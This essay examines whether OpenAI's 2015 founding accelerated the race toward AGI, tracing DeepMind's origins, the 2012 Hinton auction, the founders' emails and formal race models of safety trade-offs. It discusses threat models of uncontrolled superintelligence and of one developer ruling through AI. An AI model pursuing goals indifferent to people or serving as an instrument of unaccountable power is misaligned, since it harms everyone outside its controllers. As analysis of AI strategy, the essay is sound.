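# Whether OpenAI's founding accelerated the race toward AGI

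## The question, and AI research before OpenAI (2010 to 2015)

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, largely because they feared that Google would otherwise build artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work, though definitions vary. Google already owned DeepMind, a London laboratory founded to build AGI. OpenAI's founders made the counterweight argument, which holds that nobody could stop AI from coming and that a second, nonprofit laboratory was safer than leaving AGI to Google.

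Some of the people who worry most about AI think OpenAI's founders made things worse. Their acceleration argument is that founding OpenAI brought advanced AI closer, intensified the competition to build it, or both. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and helped define the problem of making very capable AI share human values. He said on a podcast in 2025 that OpenAI's launch day was when he realized humanity "probably wasn't going to survive this," as Big Think reported.

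### What "accelerated the race" can mean

A race, in this dispute, is competition in which each developer's fear of losing leads it to move faster or take less care than it otherwise would. People who say that OpenAI accelerated the race may be making any of three claims:

- AGI arrives earlier than it would have.
- The leading developer's lead shrinks, which leaves it less room for caution.
- More laboratories have to agree before anyone can slow down.

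An earlier arrival of AGI matters because alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, takes time. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, illustrated this with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus. In 2022 its users expected superintelligence around 2043; a year later they expected it in 2031. If they were right the second time, alignment researchers had eight years left instead of twenty. Alexander thought the forecasters had probably overreacted. The change also reflects everything that happened in AI that year, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI contributed.

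A lead is how far, in time or capability, the first developer is ahead of the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind were on course to reach AGI in 2040 and its nearest rival in 2045. DeepMind could stop for almost five years to test its systems and still finish first. If a new laboratory were on course for 2041, DeepMind could still reach AGI in 2040, but it could stop for no more than a year without losing its lead. Alexander said a developer can use up a lead only once. He also laid out the reasoning, which he doubted, for saving the lead until the end, which is that researchers learn more from two extra years with nearly dangerous systems than from two extra years with weak ones.

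The number of laboratories matters separately because it affects how hard it is to slow down. A developer far ahead of the others can decide to slow down on its own. When two are close together, each has to believe that the other will slow down too, and with five or six, a single refusal can break the agreement. A new laboratory can add to the number of parties without changing the date of AGI. It can also publish methods that everyone uses, which brings AGI sooner without changing the gap between the first and second laboratories.

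Each claim is a comparison with a counterfactual world in which nobody founded OpenAI in 2015, and nobody can observe that world. For example, a researcher might leave Google for OpenAI in 2016 and publish a better way to train neural networks in 2018. If she would have found the method at Google in the same year, OpenAI added nothing to total progress. Displacement is the part of OpenAI's work that the same people would have done elsewhere. If Google would have put her to work on advertising, and somebody else would have found the method only in 2020, then OpenAI brought it forward by two years. Google might also fill her old job with someone who would otherwise have left the field, which would increase the number of people working on AI. Even if displacement is complete, her move narrows the gap between Google and OpenAI, because Google lost a researcher and its rival gained one.

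The likely amount of displacement depends on the state of AI research before December 2015, especially who else was hiring, with how much money, and for what purpose.

### DeepMind, the first AGI company

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in 2010. Hassabis was a 34-year-old neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Legg had written a doctoral thesis on theoretical models of superintelligent machines. They wanted to build AGI, by which they meant a machine that could do anything the brain could do, at a time when few investors cared about AI of any kind. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on more than 80 interviews, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis, who knew that Thiel loved chess, spent a year preparing for the meeting. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million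 in a first round that *DeepMind and Google* (Hodson, 2019) puts at £2 million.

Yudkowsky, who says he lost hope when OpenAI launched, had himself helped DeepMind, the first AGI company, find its first large investor. According to Metz and colleagues, DeepMind's founders believed they were the right people to build the technology because they understood its risks. OpenAI's founders reasoned in much the same way five years later. Suleyman said DeepMind's founders wanted to reduce the downsides of AI and had no wish to eliminate it or pause its development. Anyone who blames OpenAI's founders for building the technology they feared has to explain why DeepMind's founders don't deserve the same blame. The usual answer is that one careful laboratory may be able to go slowly, but two may not.

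Around 2012, Hassabis secured a tour of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Over lunch in its cafeteria, Musk explained his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow the settlers there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology. His investment was $5 million, according to R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026).

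### The auction of 2012 and the hiring that followed

In the autumn of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two of his graduate students published a paper on a neural network that recognized everyday objects in photographs far more accurately than researchers had thought possible. A neural network is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules an engineer has written, and most computer scientists had given up on the idea. Within days the Chinese internet company Baidu offered the three of them $12 million for a few years' work. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz 2021) reports that Hinton guessed a technology company would pay far more to buy a business than to hire three academics. He therefore set up DNNresearch, which had three employees and no products or plans for any, and put it up for sale that December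 at Lake Tahoe, during the field's main annual conference.

Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid in the auction. Hinton hid their identities from one another and took bids by email in his hotel room. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind, which could offer only its own shares, dropped out early. Microsoft left, came back and left again. In Metz's 2021 account, it left for good at about $22 million; in his 2023 article, which cites documents from the auction, it rejoined at $37 million. Baidu and Google kept bidding until the price reached $44 million. Hinton stopped the sale there, while bids were still rising, because he and his students wanted to work at Google. One of the students was Sutskever, who left Google three years later to help found OpenAI.

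Metz likens the auction to a starting gun, and the comparison holds up fairly well. Bids are better evidence than memories, and the price came to nearly $15 million per person for people who had only their knowledge to sell. Baidu lost, but Kai Yu, the researcher who had brought the company in, believed the bidding had shown his superiors how much deep learning, as Hinton called the method, was going to matter.

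Andrew Ng, Jeff Dean and others had started a deep-learning group at Google, called Google Brain, in 2011, and Hinton's team joined it. Google's rivals responded within a year or two. In January 2014, the machine-learning researcher Mikio Braun (2014) noted that Facebook had hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, to run a new research center, and that Amazon had opened a laboratory with offices in Seattle, Berlin and Bangalore. Ng left for Baidu in 2014 to lead its research.

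By 2015 the rivalry had led to a small scandal, in which a Baidu team tested its program against the hidden answers of an image-recognition contest more often than the rules allowed. A writer in The Conversation saw this as a sign of how much the field had changed since the internet giants began fighting over its academics. The episode fits the definition of a race better than the hiring does, because the team broke a rule to get ahead. Spending also rose. The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies*, written around the time a program beat a world champion at the board game Go, cited an estimate by the data firm Quid that technology companies had spent some $8.5 billion on AI deals in the previous year, apparently 2015.

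These sums weaken any simple version of the acceleration argument. OpenAI did not start the contest for AI researchers, which was at least three years old and involved several of the world's richest companies. A researcher who turned OpenAI down in 2015 had other offers, so displacement was probably substantial. But the companies were mostly buying help with products such as speech recognition, image search and advertising. DeepMind was the only one of the four bidders at Lake Tahoe whose founders had created it to build AGI, and Hinton disagreed with Hassabis about whether AGI was a sensible goal. A contest for talent need not be a race to AGI, so people who blame OpenAI for the race can accept this history and still argue that OpenAI changed the contest's goal.

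### Google buys DeepMind

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The auction changed his mind, because a start-up that paid in shares could not keep people whom Google and Baidu would pay eight figures to hire. He was also short of money. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, according to a book review on the forum LessWrong of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

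By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind. Hassabis and his co-founders set two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did but would not accept the conditions. According to the reviewer's summary, Mallaby says Hassabis turned Zuckerberg down because Zuckerberg could not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both explanations may be true. The reviewer also believes that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

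Musk tried to stop the sale. According to R&D World, he and the investor Luke Nosek hurried to put together a rival bid in late 2013 and spent an hour on Skype with Hassabis from an upstairs closet at a party in Los Angeles. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him, meaning Larry Page, Google's chief executive. Mallaby also describes Musk trying to buy DeepMind, and places the attempt in early 2014. DeepMind's reasons for refusing are less clear, and the reviewer found little about them in the book. If another of Mallaby's details is right, Musk may have helped to bring Google in by bragging to Page about his stake in DeepMind.

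Google completed its purchase of DeepMind in January 2014. Accounts of the price run from a little over $400 million, the figure in MIT Technology Review's *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?* (2014), to the $650 million that Metz and colleagues give for Google's offer. The article's title was a fair question, because many companies had bid for deep-learning talent but Google had won both of the big contests, and it now held Hinton's group, Google Brain and DeepMind. Musk went further in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He had an interest in winning the case, and he was exaggerating, given what Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft were spending. His claim was closer to the truth for AGI, where Google probably had a long lead. The second of the three claims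 concerns how a new laboratory affects such a lead.

The purchase also intensified the competition. Fortune (2019) credited it with setting off an expensive race in Silicon Valley for AI specialists. Metz dates the start of that race to the auction a year earlier, and both dates are before OpenAI's founding.

### The ethics board

The oversight board was the only formal check on AGI that DeepMind's founders had won from Google, and it did very little. Hassabis was still setting it up late in 2014, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. The board first met on August 14, 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX. Metz and colleagues attribute the date and place to three people familiar with the meeting. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended as members. According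 to R&D World, the board never met again. DeepMind did not publish a list of members, and in January 2016 Hassabis still told reporters that the board was making good progress.

Four months after the meeting, Musk and Hoffman were both backing OpenAI. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was angry because the two had come as guests, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they heard to "double-cross him." This is Hassabis's side. The book is based on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' page for *The Infinity Machine*, although Mallaby also interviewed rivals such as Sutskever and the estranged co-founder Suleyman. Musk had reasons beyond pique for backing a second laboratory, and they need a fuller account than Hassabis would give.

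Hassabis came to doubt that the board would have restrained Google if it had kept meeting. In a passage from Mallaby's book that the LessWrong user williamkiely posted, he says that a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch." If he is right, OpenAI's founding removed little effective formal oversight. The informal contacts around the board, which had been growing all year, may still have been valuable.

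### Puerto Rico, and how much cooperation there was

From January 2 to 5, 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, held a conference in San Juan. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the program and the names. All three founders of DeepMind sat on the scientific organizing committee, with Peter Norvig, Google's research director, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Hassabis was by then leading Google's general AI efforts, according to the institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), a booklet of biographies for the event. He and Dileep George of Vicarious, a Californian start-up with similar ambitions, spoke in a session on how and when people might create human-level AI. That afternoon Musk spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself far beyond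 human ability, was science or fiction, with Legg and Yudkowsky on the panel. Sutskever was in the audience, as was Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, who later led alignment research at OpenAI.

Nearly everyone who would later argue about whether OpenAI had done harm attended this gathering at a hotel over a weekend. The organizers kept the press out and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission, so the public record consists of a timetable, some slides and a group photograph.

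The conference produced an open letter that asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial." By January 11, more than 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed it, including the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported that LeCun, the head of Facebook's laboratory, also signed. In December 2015, the month OpenAI launched, *AI Magazine* printed the letter as *Letter to the Editor*, by Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015). The ten names printed below it include Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, George, and George's co-founder Scott Phoenix.

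The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is the best documentary evidence that AGI developers cooperated before OpenAI existed, but its content is modest. The signatories agree that AI has great potential and that researchers should study how to gain its benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. They make no promise about how fast to work, what to publish, or what a company should do when it gets close to AGI. A signatory could therefore open a rival laboratory without breaking any promise in the letter. Musk, who signed it and gave the institute $10 million for safety research, more or less did so when he helped found OpenAI at the end of that year.

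The people who most wanted to prevent a race also had little money. GiveWell's August 2015 survey of the field, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, put the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Google had paid about $44 million for Hinton and two students. DeepMind's founders listened to those worried about a race, as Musk did for a weekend, but they had no control over the companies that were hiring researchers.

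The remaining evidence for lost cooperation is recollection. Alexander wrote in 2023 that a race was the big thing "alignment people" had been trying to avoid in the early 2010s. He recalled a plan to leave DeepMind alone as the first big AI company, so that it could go slowly and get everything right. He was describing the mood of a community, and he dates DeepMind's bid for a lead to 2008, two years before the company existed.

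Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more specific version in June 2025, reported in Windows Central's *OpenAI started as a "countervailing force" to Google*. He said Hassabis planned to use Google's resources to reach AGI first and then use the lead to work on safety, but Musk, Altman and Sutskever upset the plan by starting OpenAI. Kokotajlo joined OpenAI years later, so he cannot have witnessed these events. Emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit support part of the story, but they show what OpenAI's founders feared about Hassabis, which is weaker evidence of what he intended.

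Mallaby's account is the closest to a first-hand source. He writes that Hassabis thought a single project offered the best chance of safe AI, and imagined a group of elite scientists working in seclusion, somewhat like the Manhattan Project. The idea "bubbled up in conversation periodically." There is no good reason to doubt that Hassabis held it, and it makes his anger in 2015 easier to understand. But discussing the idea did not amount to an arrangement. Page had bought DeepMind outright and could have overruled its founders. Facebook and Baidu had their own laboratories and had not agreed to stand aside. The plan also required little cooperation between rivals, because it relied on DeepMind being so far ahead that it could slow down without anyone's consent, so that lead was the main thing Hassabis could lose to OpenAI.

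## Why the founders wanted a second laboratory (2015)

At the start of 2015 Sam Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), a firm that funds and advises start-ups, and did not work in AI. In a February blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he wrote that building what he called superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought such a machine was more likely to wipe people out through indifference, while pursuing some other goal, than out of malice. He guessed that it was still some way off, but found it hard to say whether that meant ten years or a hundred.

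Altman first proposed regulation. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to watch the companies developing machine intelligence and have them periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Past a certain point, developers would have to work on computers cut off from the internet, and a person would have to approve each step by which a program improved itself. Ideally the rules would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys." Altman expected most investors and large companies to comply, because they don't want to break major laws. He also thought American companies were far enough ahead to bear a little regulation.

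Later that March he asked Musk to help him write an open letter to the US government. The story of the letter comes from Musk's *Complaint* (2024), which opened his legal fight with OpenAI. Hassabis heard about the letter in April and wrote to Musk, who replied that good regulation might speed AI up in the long run, because a disaster without it could lead to a ban on research. Five days after writing to Musk, Hassabis announced the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board. Musk says that attending it convinced him the board was a façade meant to slow regulation. The timing gives his claim some support, but Google had promised the board when it bought DeepMind, so Hassabis had an ordinary reason to call a meeting. No court has settled such points. A later version of the case reached a jury in 2026, but the jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late, according to PC Gamer's *I read every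 document in the Musk vs Altman case*.

### The email of May 25

Two months after proposing the letter, Altman had another idea. On the evening of May 25, 2015, he sent Musk a short email, which a reader can find with most of the founders' other messages in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. It contains the whole counterweight argument:

1. Can anyone stop humanity from developing AI? "Almost definitely not."
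2. Somebody is therefore going to build it.
3. If so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first."
4. YC could therefore start a "Manhattan Project for AI," hire many of the fifty or so best researchers, and arrange through a nonprofit for the technology to belong to the world.

Altman added that the researchers could earn what they might at a successful start-up, and that the project would "aggressively support all regulation." Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reprints the court's copy, which has the same wording. Both sides in the lawsuit have chosen emails that help them, but the founders wrote these at the time, before anyone had a reputation or a legal case to protect.

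Altman did not explain why he believed AI was unstoppable or what was wrong with Google. Musk had tried to stop Google from acquiring DeepMind, so he needed no persuading about Google. Altman's Manhattan Project resembled the one Hassabis had imagined, but in a different laboratory.

### From the email to the announcement

By June 24 Altman had a plan for a laboratory whose mission would be "to create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment." He called this the distributed version of the future and said it seemed the safest. Safety should be "a first-class requirement." Seven to ten people would start work in a spare YC building in Mountain View. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world, and five people would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, and Facebook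 co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The researchers would get shares in YC's start-ups, so that their wealth would not depend on what they built. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

In August the two men put the idea to Sutskever, Greg Brockman and a few others over dinner. Brockman, who had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, recalls that the guests had their own ideas but that Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. Brockman and Altman then began recruiting.

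That autumn the founders worked on how the laboratory would be governed. In October Altman suggested a safety board, beginning with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, a guide to the trial exhibits. Musk answered that governance was critical because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. By November 20 the safety board had become a rule in the bylaws requiring the directors to agree before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The directors would be Altman, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders.

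Musk replied the same day that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published that email to show that he had questioned the structure from the start. Yet in another email that month, he proposed a pure charity, independent of YC, with a "crystal clear focus" on the arrival of strong AI "distributed widely to humanity." He wanted to call it Freemind to mark it as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach."

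Musk and Altman drafted the opening of the announcement on December 8. Musk promised to keep the power of digital intelligence from becoming "overly concentrated," and Altman, in a shorter version, wrote that AI should not be "concentrated in the hands of the few." OpenAI (2015) used neither phrase in the text it published on December 11. It wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely." That wording appears in the copy that Conn (2015) posted the same day in *OpenAI Announced* and in the quotation in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). OpenAI's website now omits "safely," which was the only limit on distribution in that sentence.

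Brockman and Sutskever, who signed the announcement, wrote that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory "which can prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest." They didn't mention regulation or name Google, though readers who followed the industry could infer that they had Google in mind. They also announced $1 billion in commitments. Musk had asked for that figure in an email that OpenAI later published (2024), because $100 million would sound "hopeless" compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

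Musk and Altman made the case more fully in an interview with the technology journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander (2015) quoted a few days later in *Should AI Be Open?*. Musk said that some people favored many AIs and others favored a few, and that "we think probably many is good." Altman preferred AI that everyone could use over a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. Levy asked whether they would be arming Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and contain the bad actors among them, and that many AIs would do the same. If there were only one very powerful AI and it went wrong, he said, nothing could counteract it.

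### From "nobody can stop it" to "we should build it"

If nobody can stop AI, someone will build AGI eventually. That doesn't settle when, by whom, or how hurriedly, which is what the acceleration argument is about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google alone would reach AGI in 2040, but that Google and OpenAI, competing and borrowing each other's methods, would reach it in 2035. Alignment researchers would then have five more years if Google worked alone, even though AI is unstoppable either way. To get from the first step of Altman's email to the last, he needed to show that a second laboratory would do more good than those five years.

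Altman believed that AI could not be stopped but could be influenced. In March he had thought that governments could slow some developers down, and in May he still wanted regulation. On this view, a delay is worth having, and a new laboratory that shortens it has a drawback, but he did not mention this to Musk.

He gave his reasons for the first step eight years later. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the technology would take something like a global surveillance regime, because its benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of builders is rising fast. These are good reasons to doubt that a permanent worldwide ban would work. They apply less well to 2015, when few laboratories were aiming at AGI, and by 2023 OpenAI was itself one of the growing number of builders.

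The first and third steps are also in tension. If many groups can build AI, it is hard to stop, but keeping Google from being first achieves less because others will soon follow. If Google is the only serious contender, its actions matter a great deal, but a regulator has only one company to watch. In March, Altman had predicted that a well-funded group would build it first, probably with American companies involved, and he thought regulation could reach that kind of developer. He could consistently answer that many groups would eventually build AI but that Google would do so years before them, and this is probably what he meant. The case for OpenAI would then depend mainly on Google's lead, as Hassabis's hopes for safety did.

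Musk could say that he had tried other remedies, including trying to buy DeepMind and joining its ethics board. By his own account, he also met President Obama in 2015 to argue for regulation, which never came. Altman moved faster, proposing the laboratory while his letter to the government was still a draft. In June he suggested holding the letter back until the laboratory was running, when he could release it himself without Musk's name.

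The letter seems never to have come out. According to Musk's complaint, it was published on October 28, 2015, with more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Stephen Hawking and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. This is probably a mix-up with one of the Future of Life Institute's open letters, which Hawking and Wozniak signed. Altman had planned to wait for the laboratory before releasing the letter, and in October the laboratory had no name and had not been made public. The promise to support all regulation did not last. OpenAI later lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for the most advanced AI companies, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

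### What the founders feared from Google

A developer can be dangerous because it is careless, malicious or unaccountable. A careless developer builds a system it cannot control. A malicious one controls its system and uses it to hurt people. An unaccountable one may be competent and mean well, but nobody can overrule it. The benefit of a second laboratory depends heavily on which of these Google was.

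The counterweight argument works best if the worry is that Google is unaccountable, because Google can't dictate terms when researchers, customers and governments can go to a rival whose AI is about as good. It works badly if the worry is that Google is careless, since OpenAI would have to both finish first and be careful, or develop safety methods that Google was willing to adopt. Alexander described this problem as a contest between Dr. Good, who tests her AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral "will win any fair fight." A new competitor gives Dr. Amoral another reason to hurry.

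The founders feared both dangers and often spoke as if one remedy would address both. The machine in Altman's February post kills people because nobody has made it care about them, and it would be just as deadly if a nonprofit owned it. Musk's "one ring" is a machine that obeys its owner. Alexander noticed that these were different problems. He wrote that if anybody could control the first superintelligence, that would be better than we have any right to expect, and that he would rather see Larry Page rule the world than see humanity destroyed. Even if his ranking is right, he may have dismissed the second danger too quickly, since a company that ruled with superintelligent help might be impossible to remove.

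Musk also had a reason to think Google was careless. In 2013, according to his complaint, he warned Page that AI might replace humanity, and Page replied that this would merely be the next stage of evolution and called him a "specist" for favoring his own kind. Musk told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI essentially came about because of a conversation like this, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. If Page meant it, he might have knowingly let Google build an uncontrolled successor to humanity, which would be the best argument anyone has offered for a rival. But this is Musk's version of a private argument, and it concerns Page's opinions, so it doesn't establish what Hassabis would have done.

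Hassabis hoped to use a long lead to make AGI safe, but the founders expected whoever held that lead to use it for power. Musk wrote in February 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy," and the following year, during a dispute over who would control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever agreed with him that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship." Nobody could have tested either view in 2015, but the founders had some grounds for theirs, because little was heard from the ethics board after its one meeting.

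The founders also assumed that Google would succeed soon and that nobody else would catch up. Both assumptions look weak. Facebook and Baidu had money and good researchers, and Musk's sense of timing was poor. In the same month, he said DeepMind probably had more than a 10 percent chance of building "a deep mind" within two or three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. If superhuman machines were decades away, as Altman had guessed the previous March, there was more time to try regulation before starting a rival laboratory.

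### Many AIs as a defense

Altman's answer to Levy depends on AIs having roughly equal capabilities. Brockman made this explicit when a *Wired* fact-checker wrote to him in March 2016, replying that if many agents had "about the same capabilities," they could keep any one bad actor in check. He added that OpenAI didn't claim to have all the answers. But Altman had warned in his February post that progress might look slow and then suddenly "go vertical." In that case, whoever got there first could be far ahead before anyone else could respond, and many weaker AIs would not be much protection.

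Giving many people equally capable AIs may not be enough, even if progress is gradual. The comparison with human society works where defense is about as easy as attack, which isn't always the case. Altman himself had described another great danger, an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills. One group with a capable AI might make such a virus, and millions of well-meaning people with equally capable AIs would still have to detect it, develop a vaccine and distribute it in time. The argument also depends on AIs doing what their owners want, and Altman's original worry was that they might not.

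It was also unclear what the founders meant to distribute. Altman told Levy that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. In private he had been more cautious, with his "ongoing conversation" in June about what to publish and his rule in November about the directors' consent. Brockman told *Wired* that OpenAI might hold back a dangerous technology but would give away "all the benefits." That is a much smaller promise than sharing the AI itself. A company could fulfill it by handing out the proceeds while keeping its system secret, and nobody outside would have the means to resist the company.

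The June plan had a similar problem. The five people who would decide what was good for the world included Musk and three other billionaires from the software industry, and Altman had picked them. A nonprofit, unlike Google, has no shareholders pressing for profit, but that did not make the five answerable to anyone outside their group.

### Balancing and competing

Brockman wanted OpenAI to be neutral. He told Musk in November that he hoped to collaborate widely and move the conversation toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company." He added that this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk was blunter in his welcome to the staff on launch day. He wrote that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side, and that OpenAI would "prevail" if they attracted the most talented people. In his lawsuit he describes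 the original proposal as a nonprofit that would try to catch up with Google "in the race for AGI." Although the two sides disagreed about nearly everything else, OpenAI's lawyer also described a race, telling the jury that winning it was what Musk had really cared about.

The founders' plans involved competition from the beginning. In May Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI "first," and in June he wanted OpenAI to create the "first" general AI. If OpenAI succeeded, it would replace Google as the leader, and the worry about a single leader would then apply to OpenAI. The more modest aim of balancing Google also required competition, because a laboratory ten years behind couldn't do that, so OpenAI would have to shrink Google's lead. Critics consider harmful the same competition that the founders saw as the benefit of a second laboratory.

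In their 2015 emails, the founders did not discuss whether DeepMind would work faster once it had a rival. Musk came closest to expressing doubt in April 2016, when he wrote to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to ask for an early supercomputer. He described OpenAI as a nonprofit for developing safe AGI and said he hoped it was not "paving the road to hell with good intentions." By then the founders had seen how DeepMind responded to competition, at least in hiring. On the morning of the launch, Altman had written to Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a large counteroffer and seemed to be "planning to go to war over this."

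## Race models and the first objections (2013 to 2017)

Two years before OpenAI's launch, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), a short report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled how much care a developer will take when other teams are trying to build the same AI. The model helps identify what would have to be true for a second laboratory to be dangerous, though it can't prove that founding OpenAI was a mistake.

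### How rivals affect caution

In the model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of disaster.

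A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If another team builds a working AI, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities of 1.0 and 0.4, and both know these numbers. The leader is 0.6 ahead. If it chooses safety of 0.8, its score is 0.2, and the trailing team can win by choosing safety just below 0.2. The chance of disaster would then be more than 80 percent, but the trailing team would accept that risk because losing is worth nothing to it. If the leader cuts its safety to 0.6, its score rises to 0.4. The trailing team could match that only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain, so it has no reason to try. The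 leader therefore settles on 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent.

When teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5, a lead of 0.6 is enough for complete safety. With full enmity, a new team with a capability of 0.9 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 90 percent. But a new team with a capability of 0.3 changes nothing, because only the leader's nearest rival matters. Critics of OpenAI who rely on this result have to show that OpenAI became DeepMind's nearest rival rather than another laboratory behind Facebook and Baidu.

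Armstrong and colleagues also calculated average risks for teams whose capabilities are random, between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than willingness to take risks. The table applies their formulas to teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 2.

| Whose capability each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Three teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
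| Nobody's | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% |

Adding teams raises the risk in every row. It would lower the risk if teams knew only their own capabilities and skill mattered much more than it does here. In that case only weak teams would cut corners, and the winner would be less likely to be weak with more teams in the race.

The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that sees a rival close behind may cut its precautions in response. By this logic, OpenAI's plan to publish its work carried a risk, since published results help rivals judge how close they are. But Armstrong and colleagues also recommended sharing discoveries to build trust and reduce enmity, and they suggested joint projects and mergers. OpenAI's founders instead started a new organization, and enmity on their side was high. In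 February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if it won, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

In this model, a team with no rivals always wins, so it chooses complete safety. Adding a second laboratory therefore can't reduce the risk, but only because the model assumes that a lone developer knows how to make its AI safe, wants to, and does nothing terrible with it afterward. OpenAI's founders doubted all of this about Google, so the model can't be used to decide whether Google should have had a rival. It is more useful for comparing two laboratories with three, or a long lead with a short one.

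### How rivals affect speed

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model time, so it leaves open whether a new laboratory makes AGI arrive sooner. Economists have studied a similar question with models of patent races, in which companies fund research and only the first to succeed collects the reward.

In Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), each company pays for its research at the start, and the amount determines its chance of success from then on. When more companies enter, each spends less because it is less likely to win, but their combined chance of success is higher, so the invention still arrives earlier. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption, letting companies pay as they go and stop when somebody wins. Each company then spends more when rivals enter. This version probably fits AI laboratories better, because they pay salaries and computing bills every year.

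The chances that add up are hazard rates. Gilbert's survey of this research, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006), defines the hazard rate as the probability of success per unit of time, given that nobody has succeeded yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an established laboratory has a 5 percent chance of reaching AGI in any year, which makes the average wait 20 years. A new laboratory with a 1 percent chance will probably lose the race, but it raises the total to 6 percent and cuts the average wait by more than three years, to just under 17.

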